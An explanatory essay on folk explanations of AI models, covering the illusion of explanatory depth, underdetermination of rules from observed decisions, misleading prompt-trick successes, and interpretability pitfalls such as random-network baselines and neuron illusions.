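# Folk explanations of AI models and the risk of relying on them

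## What a folk explanation of a model is, and what knowing the model would take

A folk explanation of an AI model is an informal, untested account of how the model works, which people use to make sense of its behaviour and decide what to do with it. Many are only a phrase long, such as the idea that a chatbot is "just autocomplete" or that it works harder if the user threatens it. Researchers also call these explanations folk theories. Both experts and beginners hold them.

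Suppose a man tells a chatbot in March that he is allergic to walnuts. In April he asks it for a cake recipe and gets one without nuts. He concludes that the chatbot has been learning about him from their conversations, so he stops mentioning the allergy. His explanation fits everything he has seen, and it guides his behavior. To count as knowledge, it would also have to let him correctly predict what will happen in cases he has not tried, such as after he deletes the March conversation, and be right about where the chatbot got the information, if it had the information at all.

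The idea of a folk explanation comes from cognitive psychology. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010), the Yale psychologist Frank Keil uses "folk science" for the ways of understanding nature and artefacts that people pick up without instruction in scientific principles. Keil finds them very thin as theories of mechanism. People trying to explain a cylinder lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle may name only one or two correct components. Their beliefs can also contradict each other. A child may insist that all birds fly, that a penguin is a bird, and that penguins cannot fly. Most people overestimate what they know, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

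Researchers in human-computer interaction took up the idea to study people who use systems they cannot inspect, especially social media feeds. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, describe folk theories in this setting as informal, often incomplete, and about more than how the system works. For example, a user's theory of a feed can include a belief about what the company wants. They add that researchers have mostly studied what folk theories reveal about users' perceptions, and much less whether the theories are correct. Researchers now study folk theories of chatbots too. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, used focus groups to find out how lay people explain how chatbots work.

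In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) uses "folk" to describe a kind of explanation, whoever gives it, so a researcher can hold a technical account and a folk one side by side. Several popular slogans began with specialists. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a critique of the scale of language models, the origins of their data and the harms of synthetic text. It became a folk theory once people detached it from that argument and used it as a general account of what the models are. *Accounting for Impact?*, a study of biomedical researchers in the Netherlands and the journal impact factor, borrows a definition that Rip wrote with nanotechnologists in mind. Under this definition, folk theories are expectations with some basis in experience, which nobody has necessarily checked systematically, and they are robust because a group generally accepts them. Training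 does not remove people's earlier intuitive accounts. Under time pressure, expert biologists fall back on an intuitive biology in which plants are not alive, according to research that *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments* reviews.

### Using a system, predicting it and knowing its mechanism

Someone who says "I understand this chatbot" may mean only that they know how to use it. David Edmonds, interviewing Keil for Social Science Bites' *Frank Keil on Causal Thinking* (2025), said that he turns on the switch and the light comes on, but he could not explain how the switch does this. Keil thinks children are more likely to gain only this surface knowledge from modern devices, because the mechanisms are harder to see. For example, a music box once showed its drum and metal teeth, but now it contains a chip.

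Predictive understanding is the ability to predict what a system will do on inputs one has not yet seen. It rests on a mental model, which is a person's inner picture of the system. As Popowski and colleagues define it, a mental model need not match the system's internals, but it must let the person work out how changing an input would change the output. They give the example of a language model that sorts social media posts into political and non-political ones. Most people could probably predict its answers, although the model has hundreds of billions of parameters and works nothing like a brain.

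Mechanistic understanding means knowing which parts and steps produce the behaviour, and so what would change it. Keil gives the example of drivers of older cars, who could feel the clutch plates engage and slip and so knew something about how power leaves the engine. In the same interview, Edmonds said that someone with only the statistics does not know which part to change to get a different result. Keil agreed, and added that a causal model narrows the search but finding the right part is still hard.

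The man with the allergy can use his chatbot, and he may predict its behavior well for months, as long as nobody changes the settings. To understand the mechanism, he would have to know what the system did with the word "walnuts" in March.

### What lies behind a chatbot's answer

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Developers train it on a very large body of text by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. For each token in the text, the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. Training lowers the average penalty, called the cross-entropy. Developers then usually train the same weights further on example answers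 and on human preferences between answers. After that they freeze the weights, so ordinary conversations do not change them.

To produce text, software chooses tokens from the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%. A rule that always takes the most likely token answers "yes" every time, while plain sampling answers "no" in four runs out of ten. A setting called temperature, *T*, raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. At *T* = 0.5, the probability of "yes" rises to about 69%.

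People use a deployed system, which consists of the trained model and the instructions, tools, filters, memory and settings that a company builds around it. Lin organises the subject around four distinctions and traces popular misconceptions about language models to failing to maintain one or another of them.

One distinction is between the training objective and the deployed system. Developers train the model to predict the next token, but that alone does not determine what the product can do. Lin cites results in which adding retrieved search results to the prompt improved GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6 to 49.0% on FreshQA, a set of questions that test up-to-date knowledge. Refusals can also come from the model or from the software around it. In the official app of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, filters on the company's servers can overwrite a reply about the 1989 Tiananmen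 protests, and the company also trained the model itself to refuse such topics. A user who gets a refusal has no direct way to tell which produced it.

Lin also distinguishes between a model's learned distribution and any one sample from it. Each reply is a single sample, drawn under one set of settings. This weakens the walnut story, since the man asked only once and many cake recipes contain no nuts.

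The distinction most relevant to his case is between three kinds of memory. Parametric memory is what the weights retain from training, in compressed and lossy form. Contextual memory is the text the model is currently processing, including the conversation so far. External memory consists of logs, user profiles and documents that the product keeps outside the model and may insert into a later prompt. The frozen weights cannot have stored the allergy in March. If the April recipe reflected it at all, either both requests were part of one conversation or the product had stored a note and inserted it. Deleting the note would leave the man unprotected in the second case but make no difference in the first.

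Finally, Lin distinguishes task competence from agency. A system can reliably handle a dietary restriction without caring about the person who has it. Lin holds that current models show a functional understanding, meaning they use information appropriately across many tasks, but lack unified beliefs, intentions and consciousness. Many would dispute parts of that, but people can use the distinction without settling the dispute. They only need to state which tasks a system performs and which mental qualities they are also attributing to it.

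### Convincing explanations and true ones

Users can also get explanations from software that attaches them to a model's output, or from chatbots, which will explain their own answers on request. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to the reader, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output.

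An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then produces similar ones for a model's decisions. These explanations will sound right but need not have any connection with how the model decided. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that removing a comma from a prompt can unexpectedly change a language model's output. "Because of the comma" would then be a faithful explanation, but few readers would believe it. An explanation can also be faithful when the model's answer is wrong, if it accurately describes how the model reached that answer.

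Jacovi and Goldberg worry most that a judge will read a convincing explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and assume it gives the model's real basis for the prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by reading an explanation, however carefully, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, for example by deleting the words an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. Perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, since any readable explanation simplifies, and Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring it by degrees. There was still no agreed measure in 2026, when *Enhancing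 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reported that the available tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

Even a faithful explanation can mislead if the reader completes it wrongly. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, take from psychology a set of everyday concepts with which people explain one another's behaviour, and apply them to a self-driving car that has hit a wall. Debris on the camera made the software read a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h. The car sped up to 50, struck a bump nobody had seen, and left the road. People sort such a story as follows:

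- The internal representation is what the software took the sign to be.
- The representation causes are the things that shaped this reading, here the sign, the camera and the debris.
- An external cause affects the outcome and leaves the representation alone, as the bump did.
- The contrast case is the alternative that gives the explanation its point, such as the same drive with a clean camera.

Most technical methods supply only some of these, and readers tend to guess the rest. Feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a share of the credit for one output, might highlight "Mexican" in the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" to explain why a model called it positive. The highlighting doesn't show whether the model treated the word as a nationality or a kind of food, so readers can't tell whether replacing it with "Indian" or "fish" would change the result. Other methods list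 the concepts a model has detected. If the list for a photograph of a cat includes "whiskers", a reader will assume the model detected the cat's whiskers, but it may have mistaken blades of grass for them.

These thought experiments use an imagined reader, so they show how misreadings can arise but not how often. Jacovi and colleagues do cite some evidence about the direction of the guesses. In one experiment, computer-science students studying AI, like people without that training, attributed human-like mental abilities to an AI system based on its explanations, and did so more when the explanations were in ordinary language.

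### Who acts on folk explanations, and the case in their favour

The non-experts who matter here include people who never type a prompt. Popowski and colleagues list hiring, bail and parole, rent-setting and school matching among the proposed uses of algorithms, so managers, judges and local officials must decide how far to rely on systems they did not build. Teachers work from guidance that contains folk explanations of its own. Lin cites an analysis that found personification metaphors in UNESCO's advice on generative AI. Journalists amplify the human-like terms that computer scientists use in their papers. After lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed invented case citations that came from a chatbot, some judges issued orders about "AI use" in general, although the specific danger was fabricated sources. Lin thinks legislators understate the risks when they picture AI as a mere parrot, and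 get drawn into early debates about AI rights when they picture it as a budding person.

An informal account is not a fault in itself. People can run a refrigerator without knowing the thermodynamic cycle, because they need little more than a mental model of the controls. Keil documents gaps in folk science, but calls it feasible to the extent that it helps people act effectively towards their goals and test their ideas. He also points out that scientists get by in much the same way. Most researchers who use brain scanners have a modest grasp of how the signals are processed, and rely on colleagues who know more. *Running on Empty?* argues that lay people also make up for their thin knowledge by working out which experts to trust. Complete explanation cannot be the standard, because scientific explanations are always incomplete too, as Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*.

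An explanation can even help while being false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that highlights random content words whenever a model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. Herrewijnen and colleagues want explanations to be judged partly by the decisions they support, but they still hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. The imagined software does not quite refute them, because it helps only while the highlighting matches the model's accuracy, and users would have no warning if it stopped matching.

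The refrigerator comparison has the same weakness. A refrigerator's dial works the same way every day, but a chatbot can answer the same question differently on two runs, and its maker can change the product around it. A folk explanation of a chatbot therefore needs more testing, more often, than one of a kitchen appliance. Relying on experts, Keil's main remedy, is also harder with chatbots. In the interview, he worries that people who hand over too much of their thinking can no longer tell which experts are relevant. Lin notes that when a company keeps a model's weights private, even outside specialists cannot observe which behaviour comes from the weights and which comes from filtering.

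## Why an explanation can fit everything observed and still be wrong

A bank's model approves or refuses loan applications based on three yes/no facts: whether the applicant has a steady job, whether they own a home, and whether they already have an account at the bank. These facts distinguish 2³ = 8 kinds of applicant. A rule assigns "approve" or "refuse" to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A broker who sends clients to the bank has seen the model's decisions on five of the eight kinds and wants to know which rule it follows.

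| Job | Home | Account | Decision seen | Rule 1: has a job | Rule 2: at least two of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve | approve | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve | approve | approve |
| no | yes | no | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| yes | no | no | none | approve | refuse |
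| no | yes | yes | none | refuse | approve |
| no | no | yes | none | refuse | refuse |

The broker concludes that the model approves everyone who has a job, which fits all five decisions. But a model that requires at least two of the three facts would have made the same five decisions. If an applicant has a job but rents and has no account at the bank, the broker would expect approval, but the two-of-three model would refuse.

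Eight rules fit the five decisions, because the model could approve or refuse each of the three unseen kinds, and 2³ = 8. For any one unseen kind, four of these rules lead to approval and four to refusal, so the five decisions alone give the broker no reason to expect one outcome over the other. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several accounts that contradict one another.

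The job rule is simpler, which is a reason to try it first, but the broker has not checked whether the bank's model is simple. A hundred more approvals of employed homeowners may make the broker feel surer, but all eight rules will still fit, as they will after any number of applicants of the same five kinds. Only a decision on an unseen kind can rule any out. Each one halves the number of rules left, so decisions on all three unseen kinds would leave only one. With ten yes/no facts there are 1,024 kinds of applicant, and someone who had seen 1,000 of them would still have 2²⁴ possible rules, almost 17 million. A chatbot accepts any text, so its users see a far smaller share of the possible inputs.

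### Chance successes

The loan model at least treats identical applicants identically, whereas chatbots often respond differently to the same request. *When Elo Lies* (2026) describes models that attempted the same programming contests three times. MiniMax-M2 earned a rating of 1832 on the first run, 1503 on the second and 1483 on the third, because it solved some problems on one run and failed the same problems on another. Kimi K2's rating varied by only 29 points. Users can't always switch the variation off. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites studies in which replies differed between requests even under settings that should have made them identical.

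Averages can be much steadier. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), each model answered a set of exam questions five times, and its score varied by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points. But individual answers can change while the average stays the same, and most users judge a chatbot by individual answers. Even researchers can easily be misled if they compare two methods only once. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which repeated its tests 30 times, the best reasoning strategy beat the second-best in only 77% of head-to-head runs.

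People can easily credit a useless trick with improving a chatbot's answers. Suppose a chatbot answers a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time. A user gets a wrong answer, adds "take a deep breath" to the prompt and asks again. Even if the phrase does nothing, the second answer will be right 60% of the time, and the phrase will then seem to have worked.

A more careful user might test each trick on enough questions that a useless one has only a 5% chance of seeming to work. That standard is reasonable for one trick, but if the user tests twenty useless tricks independently, the chance that at least one seems to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Similarly, if 10,000 people each test one useless trick this carefully, about 500 will get a positive result, and only they will have a success to post about. This is why controlled tests of tipping or threatening a chatbot are better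 evidence than users' reports of success.

One simple remedy is to test the winning trick again on new questions, where a useless trick again has only a 5% chance of passing. Another is to set a stricter standard for each of the twenty tests. If a useless trick has only a 0.25% chance of passing each test, the chance of any false success across all twenty stays just under 5%.

Professionals face the same problem. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) warns that researchers who use language models to analyse data could keep rewording a prompt until the output supports their hypothesis. Developers may already be doing something similar without meaning to. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare passages, with differently worded instructions. Most of the developers' published scores were above the median for the wordings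 tried, which can happen when a developer reports the prompt that worked best during development.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look inside it, which the broker cannot. A well-known neuroscience experiment suggests why they might still have to guess how it works.

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest in each of 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up the scanner's image. Sixteen voxels passed a common significance threshold, including several clustered inside the brain cavity. With a false-positive rate of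 one in a thousand, 8,064 tests should produce about eight false positives on average. After correction for the number of tests, no active voxels remained. The correction was already standard in the software, but many researchers left it out. The journal article of the same name reports that 74% of 260 relevant studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used it, compared with 21% at one conference poster session.

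*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the insides of AI models has the same weakness. Its equivalent of the salmon is a copy of BERT, an early language model from Google, with random numbers for weights. This copy was never trained, so it cannot have learned anything about film reviews. Yet when the researchers fed it sentences from reviews, some of its internal activity correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal activity, also identified the positive reviews with better than chance accuracy.

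Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations, as it did for the salmon, but the probes are a harder case. A probe on the ordinary, trained BERT beats random guessing by a wide margin at every layer. In the paper's comparison with probes on 100 randomised copies, no layer of the trained model did significantly better, though the later layers showed a clear upward trend. Words such as "awful" are already in the input, and enough of that information survives random layers for a probe to find it. A researcher who compared the trained model only with random guessing could easily take the result as evidence that the model has learned to represent sentiment.

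The proposed remedy is to make this comparison routine. Researchers run the same analysis on *B* randomised networks and count how many score at least as well as the real one. Adding one to the count and dividing by *B* + 1 gives a *p*-value, the usual measure of how surprising a result would be if only chance were involved. With 100 randomised networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Real findings can pass this test, as one did in Pythia-160m, a small model in which a probe could estimate the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Much of that information was present before the first layer, but the probe did significantly better on the final layers of the trained model than on those of randomised ones.

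The problem extends to sparse autoencoders, a newer tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of features, each ideally with a meaning people can name. Researchers often score these features by having a language model describe each one, then checking whether the description predicts which text activates it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that features from randomised language models often scored about as well as features from trained ones. Yet features from randomised models tended to respond to one or a few particular words in every layer, while those from trained models became less tied to single words in later layers. A good score can therefore show that a description fits a feature without showing anything about what the model learned.

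In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged but fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well at editing the model's behaviour. The researchers also built artificial data from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they knew what the autoencoders should find. When the features differed widely in how often they occurred, as they do in real text, three of four autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9% of them, while accounting for 71% of the variation in the data. Other measures are more discriminating. In *SAEBench* (2025), autoencoders trained on a trained model clearly outperformed those trained on a randomised one on most of the supervised tests, although one test favoured the randomised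 model.

### One neuron, three meanings

An explanation of a trained model can also depend on which examples the researcher used. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used a method that was common at the time. They chose a neuron, found the sentences that activated it most strongly, and looked for what those sentences had in common. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. A researcher who looked only at Quora could have concluded that the neuron responds to such questions. But the top sentences from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with dates, and those from a collection of novels were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

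This was typical of the neurons examined, which had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set had been selected using a neuron or at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets selected using neurons and in 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were mostly real properties of the sentences. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets selected using arbitrary combinations of neurons, though nobody had reason to think those combinations meant anything.

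Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT groups similar sentences together, so that the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of BERT's representation space, so a different collection puts different sentences at the far end. A researcher can therefore find a rule that fits every sentence seen so far but fails on the next collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions whose meaning held across all four collections they tested, and they recommend testing every interpretation on several collections.

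Researchers don't always agree on what counts as an illusion. Makelov et al. (2023) used the term for explanations obtained by altering a network's internal activity. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this definition would also make intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions.

### Many mechanisms for the same behaviour

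If the broker saw all eight decisions, only one rule would remain. The broker would then know what the model does, but not how it does it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines this gap in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", outputting 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. The inputs have only four possible combinations, so all of the network's behaviour can be observed. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, or parts of this network, that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly with everything else removed. Most of these circuits could be read as a series of logical steps in many ways, giving 45,543 interpretations, most of them incompatible with one another.

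Keeping only the simplest interpretations still left more than one. As the layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that had to learn several tasks at once had fewer interpretations. These are toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

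*The Dead Salmons* includes a case simple enough to work through by hand. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher disables B, the output stays correct, which suggests that the network relies only on A. Disabling A gives equally strong evidence that it relies only on B. These two explanations are equally simple, so simplicity is no reason to prefer either one. The researcher can test them by setting the input to 0 and forcing A to 1. The output changes to 1, which the explanation naming only B did not predict. Forcing B to 1 instead refutes the other explanation in the same way. An explanation that includes both units fits all of these results.

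For this reason, *The Dead Salmons* treats the randomised comparison as only a first step. Comparison with random networks can show that an explanation is about something the model learned, but several conflicting explanations may pass this test. When that happens, the paper recommends reporting all of them and looking for interventions that would rule some out. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would do so.

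### Plausible reasons and actual causes

When several explanations fit, people may choose the one that makes the most sense. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) explains why making sense is weak evidence that an explanation is right. The paper is about language models explaining human decisions, not people explaining a model's decisions, but the same reasoning applies.

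Suppose a language model predicts that a person will turn down a gamble and adds that the person dislikes losses. Wang separates three achievements that readers tend to confuse: predicting choices, writing a convincing reason and identifying the cause. Accuracy on new choices demonstrates the first, and readers' approval demonstrates the second. Neither shows that dislike of losses produced the decision, because a system that first predicted the choice and then composed a suitable reason would pass both tests. To support the explanation, a researcher needs a test that such a system would probably fail, such as gambles on which a person who dislikes losses would choose differently from one who dislikes risk in general. Wang also asks researchers to say beforehand which cause they mean. Otherwise, an explanation that mentions losses, attention and social pressure could be counted as correct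 whichever one turned out to matter.

The broker's explanation also sounds convincing because banks want borrowers with a steady income. But that reason comes from general knowledge about banking, and it would sound just as sensible if the model followed the two-of-three rule, or if it ignored jobs and relied on something that usually accompanies them. An explanation's plausibility depends on what the listener already believes about lending. It would be evidence about this model only if the model's builders had made it work the way the listener expects.

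People are also poor at reporting the causes of their own decisions, so one objection is that it is unfair to ask more of a language model. Wang replies that psychologists therefore check people's reports against other evidence, and that accounts from language models need the same treatment. Wang still sees a use for plausible reasons, which can suggest causes worth testing.

### When a wrong explanation predicts well enough

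The broker might answer that none of this matters as long as the job rule predicts the bank's decisions. Many philosophers of science would sympathise, and *The Dead Salmons* similarly holds that a network has no single correct explanation and that explanations are tools for prediction and control. Researchers have observed people predicting a system well from a wrong account of it.

How often a wrong explanation fails depends on which cases come up. Suppose the model requires two of the three facts, and 2% of the broker's clients are employed renters with no account, while the rest belong to the five familiar kinds. The job rule is then right 98% of the time, and a better explanation would barely help the broker decide which clients to send to this bank. Now suppose the broker opens an office near a university, and 60% of the new clients are recent graduates with a first job, a rented flat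 and no account. The job rule is wrong about all of these graduates. The broker could not have foreseen this from the record, because it contained no such clients.

The rule can also fail with familiar clients when someone acts on it. A client with a job and a house but no account asks whether she should sell the house before applying. The broker has seen the bank approve people exactly like her and knows that she will keep her job, so he tells her to go ahead. After the sale, she is an employed renter with no account, and the model rejects her application. Advice is riskier than prediction in this respect because it is meant to change a client's situation, and the change can move the client out of the group for which the rule worked.

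The bank may then replace the model. The five decisions came from the old model, so all 256 rules are possible again unless the broker has some reason to think the new one is similar. Chatbot users face model changes more often than borrowers do, and the company does not have to announce them. Using a fixed version may not prevent changes in behavior. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) challenges the common assumption that the same version, given the same prompt and settings, produces replies with the same probabilities at all times.

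*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar standard to AI researchers. It proposes three increasingly hard tests of whether they understand training: predicting how a model will turn out, correcting the training during the run, and designing a procedure that reliably gives the desired result. Developers can already use a model's size and computing budget to predict one quantity well, the average penalty for wrong guesses about the next token. But they can do this by fitting a curve to earlier runs, without knowing what causes the pattern. Biderman and colleagues therefore regard successful prediction as necessary for understanding but not sufficient.

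They do give more credit to predictions about cases unlike those a theory was built on. In 1862 Charles Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the end of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long, and predicted that the island must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. The broker could try a similar test by asking the bank about an employed renter with no account. The job rule and the two-of-three rule give opposite answers for that applicant, so the bank's reply would rule out one of them, but the other and three more rules would still fit.

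## Psychology experiments on overrated understanding

If the broker had written down his rule about the bank's model, he might have noticed that he had never seen a decision on an employed renter with no account. People seldom check their explanations this way. For more than twenty years, psychologists have asked people to write out explanations, mostly of household objects, that they thought they had, and their confidence usually falls once they try.

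### Rating, explaining and rating again

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure, which later researchers have adapted many times:

1. Participants learn to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
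2. They rate how well they understand the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They write a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, in which each step causes the next.
4. They answer a question that requires knowledge of the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation. Someone who knows how a cylinder lock works, for instance, should be able to say how a thief could pick it.
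5. They rate their understanding again on the same scale.

Participants rated their understanding lower after explaining than before. Other researchers later calculated the size of the drop from the means and standard deviations in two of the 2002 studies, and Gaviria and Corredor give it as *d* = 0.49, or about half a standard deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 69% of the second ratings would be below the average first rating. The effect is moderate, and most people did not go from thinking they were experts to thinking they knew nothing.

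The first of these studies had only 16 participants, all Yale students, but researchers have since found the drop in children, in adults with expertise, and for topics including everyday devices and the consequences of government policies. Rozenblit and Keil also warned people beforehand that they would be tested. The warning made the drop smaller but did not remove it, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Skeptophilia's *the illusion of understanding* (2015).

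People overrate themselves in many ways, so Rozenblit and Keil needed to show that explanations were a special case. They ran similar tests on facts, such as the names of capital cities, on procedures, such as how to cook pasta, and on the plots of films. In *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) recount that people did not overrate their knowledge of procedures, and overrated their knowledge of facts and plots much less than that of mechanisms. They criticise Rozenblit and Keil's 2002 account of why these kinds of knowledge differ, and look for the reason in how people process relations between things.

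This contrast suggests that chatbot users may judge fairly well whether they know how to write a prompt, which is a procedure, but misjudge whether they know why the prompt works.

### Four proposed causes

Rozenblit and Keil proposed four reasons why people misjudge explanations in particular.

People may confuse what they can see with what they remember. Someone looking at a bicycle can work out how the pedals turn the back wheel, and may think they already knew. But they may not be able to say where the chain goes once the bicycle is out of sight.

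People may confuse a label, or a description of what a part does, with knowledge of how it works. A driver who knows that the brakes stop the car may feel that this explains braking, without knowing how a light push of the foot can stop a ton of metal. Each part has smaller parts, and people can mistake understanding one level for understanding the level below. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* applies this idea to students, who may follow what happens in a video of a physical phenomenon and assume they have also understood the mechanism. "It's a neural network" can have the same effect on a chatbot user, because the label is correct but doesn't explain why the chatbot gave one answer and not another.

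Explanations also have no clear end point. When people are asked for the capital of France, they can tell whether they have recalled it. But someone explaining how a zip works could stop at "the slider pushes the teeth together", with no sign that they have stopped too early, or go on to the shape of the teeth and the wedge inside the slider.

Finally, people rarely practise explaining mechanisms. Someone who retells a film's plot badly will soon see that a friend is confused, and someone who forgets the salt when cooking will taste the mistake. But people hardly ever have to explain how a lock works, so they have few failures to remember when they rate their understanding of locks.

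All four causes are plausible, but Gaviria and Corredor acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on which ones matter. They add that it is hard to explain with any general account of this kind why people overrate their understanding of some mechanisms more than others. Graduates, for example, overestimate how well they can explain topics from their own degree subject, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. If this carries over to AI, people with some technical training may be especially likely to overrate their explanations of a chatbot.

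### Knowing how to use a thing and knowing how it works

The question "How does this work?" can be about how to use something or about its mechanism. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, suspected that people rate their understanding highly partly because they answer the easier question about use.

Zemla and Corral asked 329 undergraduates how well they understood the workings of 41 devices, including a stapler, an air fryer and a car. Half of the students saw each device whole, and the other half saw it with its parts exposed, such as a car with its bonnet open or a stapler in six pieces. On a 7-point scale, the average rating was 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for those with exposed parts. Ratings were lower with the parts exposed for every device except a spray bottle, which showed almost no difference. In a second experiment, without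 pictures, students answered true-or-false questions about either mechanism or function and were not told whether their answers were right. Those who answered questions about mechanism then rated their understanding of devices lower than those who answered questions about function.

The picture experiment also bears on the idea that people confuse what they can see of a device with what they remember about it. In the 2002 studies, people initially rated their understanding higher for devices with more of their parts in view, as that idea predicts. But such devices also tend to have fewer parts, so people may have rated a bicycle higher than a television because it is simpler. When Zemla and Corral showed more of the same device's parts, ratings fell. Seeing a mechanism can evidently remind people of what they don't know, at least when they seldom see its parts.

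Two earlier experiments that Zemla and Corral review support their account. In one, people rated their understanding of how a ballpoint pen's parts enable it to work lower than their understanding of how a ballpoint pen works. The lower ratings were also closer to the ones people gave later. In the other, people lowered their ratings of how well they understood political policies after explaining how a policy would work, but not after listing reasons for it. A chatbot user who lists good reasons for believing a folk explanation may therefore never find the gaps in it.

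Rozenblit and Keil, however, concluded that confusing use with mechanism was a small factor. They found the drop in ratings for earthquakes and tides too, which people do not operate. The drop seemed somewhat larger for devices, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Another team tried to get people thinking about mechanisms by first asking them to describe how they do things such as driving a car, but this did not change their initial ratings. Zemla and Corral reply that describing how to drive is still describing a procedure. Their results show that the framing changes the rating, but not which rating is more accurate, because they did not measure what their students knew.

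Lowering people's ratings of their own understanding does not necessarily make them more open to changing their minds. In *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* (2023), people who had just failed to explain a policy were expected to be easier to persuade with a message about it, but they changed their position less than people who had not tried to explain it.

### What the second rating measures

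A person's rating of their own understanding can drop for reasons other than the discovery of a gap in their knowledge. One is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. Suppose a woman's understanding of locks, zips and pianos never changes, but she is equally likely to rate it 3, 4 or 5 for each item, depending on her mood. If an experimenter retests only the items she rated 5, her second ratings will average 4, even though her opinion of her own understanding hasn't changed. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, raise this problem for a related finding, the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who do badly on a test overestimate how well they did.

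Regression to the mean is a less likely explanation of the 2002 results. Rozenblit and Keil chose in advance which items participants would explain, rather than picking items a participant had rated highly. Random variation in ratings should also have produced similar drops for procedures and film plots, unless people's initial ratings of those were much less extreme.

A shift in how people use the scale is harder to rule out. Someone may rate his understanding of a toilet at 5, try to explain the siphon, and realise that the experimenter expects more than he first thought. If he then lowers his rating to 3, he could be applying a stricter standard without changing his opinion of his own knowledge. The training with examples of shallow and deep understanding was meant to fix the standard from the start, but people may not grasp how much detail a 5 requires until they try to provide it.

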